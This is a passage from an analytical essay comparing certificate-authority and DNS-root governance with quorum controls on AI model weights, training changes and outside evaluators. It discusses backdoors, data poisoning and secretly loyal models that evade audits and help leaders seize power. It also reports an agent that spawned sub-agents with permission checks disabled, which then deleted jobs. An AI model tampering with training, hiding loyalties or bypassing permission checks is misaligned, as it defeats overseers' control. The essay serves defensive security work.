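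Sanctioning a larger CA would break more websites. eMudhra lost its first root within days, whereas Symantec's customers had years to prepare. As of September 2025, Let's Encrypt had issued almost half of all unexpired website certificates. Browser makers would find it very hard to remove Let's Encrypt quickly if it misbehaved, so the threat of removal is weakest there, even though its failure would matter most.

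### The power of browser makers

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which CAs almost every browser trusts. Google has the most influence, because Chrome has the most users. It also owns Google Trust Services, one of the largest CAs, so it can shut down its competitors' certificate business. A CA that disagrees with a decision has no independent body to appeal to before it takes effect.

In the Entrust case, Google argued that CAs have a privileged position and in return owe it to the public to follow agreed rules. Browser makers can also point to some limits on their power. They discuss most failures in public, where CAs can answer and outsiders can check the evidence. A company that disagrees with Google can set its own copies of Chrome to keep trusting a root, and the Chrome Root Program says this setting overrides the restrictions on eMudhra. Google has also made decisions that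 hurt its own CA, such as Chrome's rejection of P-256.

None of this removes the conflict of interest, but the alternatives have a worse record. Auditors passed Symantec year after year, and the CA/Browser Forum can't punish its members. Governments could also judge CAs. A European Union regulation adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from CAs that member states have approved. Browser makers with well-founded security concerns about such a CA may take precautions, but they must explain themselves to the authorities. Fina was on the EU's list of approved providers throughout the 18 months in which it issued certificates for 1.1.1.1.

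The best safeguard against abuse is probably that four root programs decide separately and publish their reasons. If Google removed a competitor without good cause, the other three could keep trusting it, and the disagreement would be obvious. But separate decisions also leave some users less protected than others. Windows users, for example, were less protected against Fina.

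## Could a quorum protect AI model weights?

Browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority, so the web can survive even if people discover some false certificates late. AI developers have no such remedy, because nobody can make a stolen copy of a model's weights stop working.

### Why nobody can revoke a stolen copy

A forged certificate stops working once the victim's software rejects it, but a thief can keep using stolen model weights with enough accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Running a stolen model costs very little compared with training it. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, notes that the thief can also remove the model's safety measures and retrain it for harmful purposes. The AI company Anthropic notes in its May 2025 report on security measures that a thief who runs the model elsewhere escapes the developer's monitoring.

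Changing the encryption key after a theft protects only the copies that haven't been stolen. Even Postbank could replace 12 million cards, but a developer can do little except wait for the stolen model to become outdated. Detecting a theft afterwards is therefore much less useful for model weights than for certificates, and the controls have to stop the thief before they get the whole file.

### One design, step by step

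Suppose a developer has trained a model whose weights take up two terabytes, and wants any use of them to need the agreement of three people out of five. It could combine an HSM, a quorum and the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with an AI security company:

1. A program generates a random 256-bit data key, encrypts the weights with it and deletes the readable copy.
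2. An HSM wraps the data key under a master key that never leaves the HSM in readable form. The developer stores the wrapped key with the encrypted weights.
3. A server starts an approved program in a protected area of its hardware. The hardware hashes the program and signs a statement containing the hash and a new public key. The matching private key exists only in the protected area.
4. Three of the five holders check which model, program and server the request is for, and approve it with their cards.
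5. A key service connected to the HSM checks the signed statement. The HSM then unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the server's new public key.
6. The server recovers the data key inside the protected area, decrypts the weights and starts answering users.

The signed statement, called the remote attestation, lets the key service refuse a server that runs altered software. It also prevents an intruder who intercepts the data key in step 5 from reading the key.

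If each holder is available on 90% of days and has a 5% chance of being corrupt, as in the earlier comparisons, at least three of the five are available on 99.1% of days. The chance that three or more are corrupt is 0.12%. The developer also needs a backup of the master key, because losing the key would mean losing the model. Keeping an unencrypted copy of the weights instead would give thieves an easier target.

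Encrypting the weights lets the holders guard a 32-byte key instead of two terabytes of data. But a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key, which is easy to smuggle out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that developers can keep encrypted weights in less secure places, such as ordinary cloud storage. That is true as long as the key stays safe, but a cautious developer would guard the encrypted file as well.

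### Approving servers or approving rules

Asking three people to approve each server works for a model that researchers use a few times a year. But if a commercial service had 10,000 servers and each restarted once a month, the holders would get a request about every four minutes, day and night, and would soon approve requests without reading them.

The practical alternative is for the holders to approve a rule, such as "release this key to any server running the program with this hash". The key service then applies the rule automatically, much as a CA uses its issuing key to sign certificates without a meeting.

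The rule is then an attacker's easiest target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights, and edits the key service's policy to allow themselves to decrypt the weights. The five holders might be honest and careful, but the attacker wouldn't need their approval. Every change to the rule therefore needs the same three approvals, and no administrator should be able to bypass them.

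If the developer ran the key service on its own machine, the cloud administrator would no longer control the service. But the developer would then have to build a service that protects its keys and checks attestations correctly, which is hard.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs the weights, much like the ceremonies at the DNS root. This suits a dangerous model that is mostly in storage. A commercial service has to replace failed servers at any hour, so it needs the key service online.

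### Where the quorum's protection ends

The quorum stops protecting the weights in step 6, when they enter the accelerators' memory in readable form. The server can then use them without further permission, and anyone who can read that memory can copy the model. One copy of a very large model needs several accelerators, and a busy service runs many copies. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it offered its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

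The DNS root key is much easier to protect:

| | DNS root key | Weights of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About a kilobyte | Several terabytes |
| Use | About four times a year | Continuous |
| Where the readable form exists | Inside a few HSMs | In the memory of many accelerators |
| Remedy after theft | Resolvers install a new trust anchor | None for the stolen copy |

An HSM can sign without releasing the key, but no HSM has enough computing power to run a large AI model, so the weights have to be loaded onto accelerators. The quorum can't control what happens to them there.

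The size of the weights helps the developer because large files take longer to steal. Copying two terabytes would take more than two days at 10 megabytes per second and 23 days at one megabyte per second. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary, but expected to make them strict enough that a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed. A thief who could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would need only a quarter of the time.

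### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing makes an accelerator behave more like an HSM. The hardware isolates the model's memory from the operating system and the machine's administrators, and it disables debugging tools that could read the weights. People with privileged access to the host, the network or the data centre can still switch the machine off, but according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, they shouldn't be able to see the weights through their normal controls.

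The developer no longer has to trust those people with its weights, but it still depends on others:

| Who | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | A flaw breaks the isolation, or a leaked signing key lets an ordinary computer pass as a protected one |
| Attestation service | It accepts false evidence about a server |
| Administrators of the key service | They add a malicious program to the approved list |
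| Authors of the approved software | Their program leaks the weights, deliberately or through a flaw |

One company can fill two of these roles. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a server sending its evidence to a key service, which forwards it to an attestation service. The attestation service compares the evidence with a list of known good values and can pass evidence about specialised hardware to the manufacturer's verification service, so NVIDIA may both make the chip and decide whether it is genuine. Someone who compromised both functions could get the key without approaching any of the five holders.

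Attestation also doesn't show that the approved program is safe. If the program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the hardware will still attest to it. eMudhra had a similar problem when its staff correctly followed a faulty script.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved inspect the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical program. Each holder could then have an independent expert compile the code and check that the hashes match before approving the program. Without this check, whoever controls the build machine could add code that leaks the weights, and the holders would unknowingly approve it. The program only has to load and run models, so one version can serve many models, and the holders would have few versions to approve and could take their time over each.

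### Which chips support it, and what it costs

In early 2026, NVIDIA's accelerators were apparently the only ones used by the leading American developers that had confidential computing on the chip itself:

| Accelerator | Protection, according to elsiejang1 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | On the chip |
| AMD Instinct | An encrypted link to a protected processor, but no protected area on the accelerator |
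| Google TPU | Secure start-up, but no memory encryption on the chip |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by Amazon's wider system, but no memory encryption on the chip |

Anthropic uses NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips. If it had released its weights only to accelerators with on-chip protection, it could not have used much of its computing capacity. A developer can reserve its most sensitive model for the better-protected chips, but this becomes harder as the developer rents more kinds of hardware.

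NVIDIA's support for confidential computing also has gaps. The H100, a Hopper chip, restricts access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it, and some information about its activity remains visible from outside. Hopper chips can't use confidential computing for large training runs. Blackwell, the next generation, has started to address this and encrypts traffic between accelerators that work on the same model.

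Confidential computing seems to slow language models only modestly. In a 2024 benchmark of the H100, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that it slowed most typical queries by less than 7% and had almost no effect on larger models with long inputs. Most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the accelerator. The result may not apply to a model spread across many accelerators, but on this evidence limited hardware support is a bigger obstacle than lost speed.

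### Running a model that nobody assembles

Threshold signatures let several people sign without assembling the key. Several servers can run an AI model in a similar way, with each server holding only a random-looking share of every weight.

Suppose one weight is 3. In arithmetic modulo 17, one server could hold 8 and another 12, because 8 + 12 = 20, which has remainder 3 when divided by 17. If the user's input is 5, the first server calculates 5·8 = 6 and the second calculates 5·12 = 9. Their results add up to 15, which is 5·3, though neither server has the weight.

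If the servers pooled their results, both would know that an input of 5 gave 15 and could work out the weight. They therefore have to keep the result in shares and multiply it by the next weight, which is also in shares. Multiplying two shared numbers involves products of one server's share with the other's, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages. A large model does billions of multiplications for each word it produces, and steps such as comparing two numbers need even more communication.

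Published systems are far too slow for commercial use. *PUMA* (2023), by Dong and colleagues, describes a system that took about five minutes to produce one token, a word or part of a word, from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. *SIGMA* (2023), by Gupta and colleagues, describes a faster GPU-based system that ran a 13-billion-weight model once in 44 seconds, after preparatory work. An ordinary GPU server runs a model of that size once in a small fraction of a second.

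These figures are three years old, and newer systems are probably faster. But the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and users expect dozens of tokens per second. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that a related idea, computing directly on encrypted weights, was also not yet practical at the necessary scale.

Secret-shared models would also need servers under separate control. If one company ran them all, an administrator with access to every server could collect the shares and add them up. Splitting the servers among independent companies in different places would prevent this but would slow the exchange of messages further.

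### What developers do now

Anthropic already requires a second person to approve an employee's access to model weights at the time of the request. The employee must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said the aim was to remove permanent, high-level access to weights. It also planned to set out fake weights as traps, which could reveal an intruder before they reached the real ones.

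Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls would stop every employee. Its current security standard, ASL-3, excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. The term includes not just trained spies but anyone who has access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process weights. The exclusion therefore applies to the people who use the two-person system. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

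The second approval still makes theft harder for these people, and it protects against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. But its value depends on how carefully the approver checks each request, and a busy colleague may accept any plausible reason.

Anthropic also excludes attacks by states that specifically target it. According to a security blog's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company says neither it nor any other leading developer can yet reliably stop such attackers or sophisticated insiders. In the report, Anthropic lists ten controls on weights, including two-person approval, but withholds caveats about six of them. Keeping weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether two-person approval is among the six.

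RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights in a 2024 report. Levels 4 and 5 are for models with dangerous capabilities and cover attacks by states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, both levels require approved, audited and signed software, and an encryption key that the protected hardware itself generates and stores. They also require protection against physical attacks, which RAND said accelerators lacked at the time.

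The design with a master key in an HSM would not meet RAND's top levels, because that key exists outside the protected hardware. Moving the key inside would remove one place where it could be stolen, but some protected areas have no permanent storage, so the key could be lost if the power failed. A quorum could still approve the software, even if its members held no part of the key.

A quorum is not a standard recommendation either. In a separate security guide, RAND lists 19 controls for model weights, including encryption, isolated storage and role-based access, but none requires a second person's approval.

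In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to go further. At the highest security level in its safety framework, weights would be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally", according to elsiejang1, so even several people acting together could not normally get a copy. The plan depended on confidential computing in Google's TPUs, which still lacked it in early 2026.

Anthropic is working towards stricter isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that completely isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a prototype that checks whether a reply came from a particular set of weights. This check might expose a compromised server that hid pieces of the model in its replies.

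### Thieves, insiders and the people in charge

A quorum makes stored weights much harder for an outsider to steal, because stealing one employee's password and security key is no longer enough. The thief's better option is to attack a running server, where the weights are already readable.

Outsiders may also be content to use a model without copying it. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key for its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key worked for about two weeks on Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, so a quorum guarding them would have made no difference. But Anthropic was able to end the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

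A quorum works best against a single dishonest employee, provided that no employee has another route to the weights. Developers have reason to plan for this threat. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference*). A quorum can't stop anyone from recording a meeting. OpenAI also said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, so the case doesn't test the controls on them.

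The insider may also be a program. The August 2026 account describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but had no monitoring record to confirm it. A holder who approves an employee's access should therefore also ask which programs will be able to use it.

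A quorum offers almost no protection against leaders who appoint all five holders, because the holders are not independent of the people they are meant to restrain.

Appointing outsiders would help, as it does at the DNS root, but five people can't be split evenly between employees and outsiders, and in a three-of-five quorum the side with three could act alone. A four-of-six quorum with three from each side would solve this, because any four must include at least one employee and one outsider. Each side could then block the other, so the outsiders could stop the company from using its own product.

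Even this works only if the leadership has no other copy. In most cases, a model's weights are readable during training, before anyone has encrypted them for the quorum. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to address this. The developer could tighten security around training and destroy the readable weights afterwards, but outsiders would have to trust that it had destroyed them. Or it could train the model inside protected hardware from the start, so that the developer never had a readable copy. The leadership would still own the computers and the training data, and could order another model trained without those restrictions.

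## Could a quorum govern training runs and model changes?

An engineer who can alter a model's training can make the model serve their own purposes without stealing it, and their employer will then deploy it to millions of people. A quorum could guard against this if its approval were required for the decisions that shape a model, as well as for access to the finished weights.

### Decisions that could need several signatures

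Some of these decisions concern reward code, which scores a model's attempts at a task during training. Others concern checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model's weights.

| Decision | What the approvers would sign | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | The plan and the safety evidence | The run departs from the plan |
| Change training data or reward code | A hash of the new files | The files teach something the approvers didn't notice |
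| Alter a deployed model's standing instructions | The full text | Someone adds instructions by another route |
| Release a checkpoint | A hash of the weights, with test results | The tests miss a hidden behaviour |
| Give someone internal access to a model without its safeguards | A name, a purpose and an end date | The person uses the access for something else |

Standing instructions are the easiest to control, because approvers can read all of them in a few minutes. In May 2025, the AI company xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI announced that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization. Whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process. The company then started publishing Grok's instructions, which helps people detect changes that the review process fails to prevent.

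### The case for shared approval

The main argument for these controls comes from work on how someone could use AI to seize power. Coups have usually required help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) warns that AI systems could do this work instead. The leader of an AI company might secretly train a model to be loyal to them personally, and that model could pass the loyalty on to any successors it helped build. Forethought recommends that developers look for such loyalties in their models, training data and training code.

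With a quorum, the plotter would again need other people's cooperation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, explain why this is harder to enforce on executives than on junior staff. Junior researchers and engineers can reach the data and training systems directly, but they normally can't change the rules. Executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews meant to catch them.

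Simple backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger, are already feasible. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable enough to scheme for a hidden master, but might be soon. Developers would do better to set up the controls before then, because a secretly loyal model could help its master get around any controls added later.

### One change to reward code, step by step

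In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, the reward code scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an engineer named Dana wants the reward code to take marks off long answers. A strict scheme might work like this:

1. Dana signs the change with a key on her security card. The signature covers a hash of all the code, settings and data files for the run, so nobody can add anything later.
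2. A reviewer from another team reads the change. They also run the old and new code on 10,000 earlier answers and read the ones whose scores changed most.
3. Three of five approvers, including the reviewer but not Dana, sign the same hash.
4. Two separately managed machines compile the code, and the change goes ahead only if the resulting programs are identical.
5. Each server in the training cluster proves by remote attestation which program it is running. A key service releases the key to the training data only if the quorum has approved that program.
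6. The cluster saves each checkpoint with a signed record of the program, the data and the previous checkpoint.

Without step 5, the approvals would bind only people who chose to follow the procedure. An intruder could insert a change after the approval, as the DigiNotar intruder did with certificate requests. Step 6 helps against what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. They consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence.

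Step 5 is hard to build now, partly because NVIDIA's Hopper chips can't use confidential computing for large training runs. A developer could have ordinary cluster software check the signatures instead, but that software's administrators could then bypass the quorum.

Even with better hardware, approvers also could not fully check some changes. Reward code often uses another AI model to grade answers, so Dana's change might be one line replacing version 6 of the grader with version 7. The hash can cover the new grader's weights, but nobody can tell what the grader will reward by reading billions of numbers. Comparing the two versions' scores on earlier answers would reveal a crude bias, but would miss a grader that behaves differently only on a rare subject.

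### How a training run differs from a key ceremony

At a DNS root ceremony, the participants compare 32 words and sign a short list of keys. Everyone can see the whole request, and the right answer is known in advance.

Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens. Someone who read 400 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 21,000 years to read one trillion. Approvers must therefore rely on samples and automatic filters, and neither works well against a careful attacker. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. An approver who read a random million documents from a data set of a billion would have a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250. The experiment's main backdoor only made models produce gibberish, so a subtler one might need more documents.

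An approver who saw a malicious document might not recognise it either. In another experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. An outsider could also plant text that a quorum then approves along with the rest of the training data. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that later became part of the training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past its safety measures.

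A hash is much less informative about a model than about a key. It can show that the checkpoint a company deploys is the one it tested, but not whether that checkpoint has a backdoor. Testing the finished model can miss tampering too. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes deliberately built secret loyalties that auditors missed when they could examine only the models' behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to think that some tampering can't be detected in a finished model.

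These results make control of the training process more important, because inspecting the finished model can't replace it. They also limit what an approval shows. Three signatures are good evidence that nobody made a change secretly, but much weaker evidence that the change is safe.

### Checking that a run followed the approved plan

An inspector could check a training run by repeating part of it and comparing the results, but the same program often gives slightly different results each time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are.

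In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After they fixed the order of calculation, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the fixed version took about 60% longer than ordinary software. These tests involved running a model rather than training it, but reinforcement learning also runs the model constantly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical training results on three types of NVIDIA chip, with models of 23 million and 117 million weights.

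If a training run could be repeated exactly, an inspector could spot-check it. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 intervals and publishes a hash of the checkpoint at the end of each. An inspector then repeats 100 intervals chosen at random, which takes about 1% of the original computing. If someone departed from the approved code or data in 100 intervals, the inspector would have a 63% chance of repeating at least one of them, but the chance would be 1% if the tampering affected only one interval.

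The inspector would need the checkpoints and the training data, which developers are reluctant to show anyone. With a cryptographic proof of training, an outsider could confirm that a model came from particular data by the declared method without seeing either the model or the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a proof that takes 130 milliseconds to check. But creating it took 15 minutes per training step for a network of 10 million weights learning from 16 examples at a time. Leading models are tens of thousands of times larger, so this method is far from practical for them.

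Signing a finished model is easy by comparison. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes all of a model's files, signs the list of hashes, and can record the signature in a public log. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the files haven't changed since the developer signed them.

Most users of leading models never download the weights, so a signature on the files does not help them. Apple keeps a public log of the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and its devices refuse to send data to a server whose attested software isn't in the log. An AI developer could log hashes of its models and standing instructions in the same way. Customers could then confirm that they were getting the same model as everyone else, though not that it was free of hidden loyalties.

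### Delay, routine approval and the power to appoint

If a developer's staff made 200 changes a day to training code and data, and two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every change, reviewing would take about 133 hours a day. That is full-time work for about 17 people who could otherwise do research. In a race between companies, managers would press reviewers to go faster, and reviewers who had approved 1,000 harmless changes would probably read the next one less carefully.

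The developer could require the full quorum only for changes to reward code, data sources and the approval system itself, and accept one reviewer for other changes. This is a reasonable compromise, but it gives an attacker a reason to hide a malicious change in a part of the system that needs only one reviewer.

OpenAI has started using a slower kind of approval for whole training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* lists the internal checks. A colleague looks for holes in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody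 acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.

Giving everyone a veto suits a training run much better than a root key, since an absent reviewer only delays the run. The automatic pause is also a sound choice, because it stops the run when staff are too distracted or overworked to review it.

But a chief executive could get every required approval by dismissing a reluctant reviewer and appointing a compliant one the next day. A delay would make this harder. Resolvers wait 30 days before they trust a new DNS root key, and a training cluster could also wait 30 days before accepting a new approver's signature, while the company notified its board and staff. The executive could still order engineers to reinstall the cluster without the rule, but more people would then know what was happening and have a chance to refuse.

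### What outside assessors can do

The DNS root relies partly on its outside crypto officers to deal with this problem. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also brought in outsiders, but gave them different powers.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators access like an employee's. He described their role as verifying that the developer keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess models and training (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

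OpenAI followed in November, giving four organisations narrower access. Transluce, one of the four, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and OpenAI decides whether they can see anything more.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and records |
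| Can the company veto the report? | No | No such right in the published terms |
| Can it have material removed? | Yes | It can request this for non-public information |
| Can the assessor stop a training run? | No such power in the published role | No such power in the published terms |

As far as the published terms show, none of these assessors can block anything. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has said since 2024 that this committee can delay a model's release, so a finding might lead to a block, but only if the committee decided on one.

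Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors represent an authority that can order a bank to stop. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, makes a similar point in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warning that the evaluations may have little effect if developers don't give the findings much weight in their decisions.

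Reporting alone can still be valuable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of a METR review under earlier terms, although it did not remove anything. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has now given up that veto. The right to redact still matters, though. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know that material is missing, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

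Assessors also need to find out what the company hasn't thought to show them. Critics told NPR that the assessors at OpenAI could not read staff's internal messages and that at least some could talk freely only to employees on an approved list (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further limit on Apollo, which can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

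Certificate Transparency also relies on reporting, but when browser makers stop trusting a CA, their browsers reject its certificates. A critical report has no comparable effect on a training run. Assessors would become keyholders only if a developer built a cluster that won't start certain runs without an outsider's signature, and a contract or law stopped the developer from removing that requirement.

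An outside keyholder with a veto could delay a company for bad reasons or leak its plans to a rival. One who depends on the company for income might never use the veto. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which a large consulting firm may struggle to meet.

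A sensible first step would be a narrow veto over rare decisions, such as removing an approver or giving someone a model without safeguards. Outsiders would have time to study each request properly, and ordinary research would not have to wait for them.

### Counting approvals when AI agents write the code

A two-person rule depends on people writing and reviewing the changes. Banerjee and Aarne write that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. If one AI agent writes a change to reward code and another reviews it, the record may show two approvals even though no person has read the change.

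AI reviewers could help a great deal with the volume of changes, because they can read every line without getting bored. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so independence is a problem, as it is with human keyholders. If 8% of malicious changes fool every copy, at least 8% will get past the AI reviewers, however many copies are added.

Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, because a model with goals of its own might tamper with the training of its successor. Such a model shouldn't approve changes to that training, and neither should a second copy of it, which might share its goals. A reviewer from another developer would be more independent, but the company would have to show its training code to a competitor's system. It could avoid this by running a competitor's open-weight model on its own computers, but that reviewer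 would be less capable.

Whoever writes the reviewing agents' instructions controls their votes. If one executive can tell all of them to accept a certain kind of change, their approvals amount to one approval from that executive. Developers should therefore count all agents that share a model, or take instructions from the same person, as a single approver, and require human approvers in any quorum that includes agents.

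The human approvers' signatures also need protection from the agents. If an approver leaves a security card in a computer that an agent controls, the agent may be able to sign in the approver's name. Requiring a physical touch for each signature would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the approver read the change. An approver who reads only an agent's summary is relying on the agent's judgment. For reward code, at least two of the human approvers should examine the change and some of the rescored answers themselves before they see any agent's assessment.
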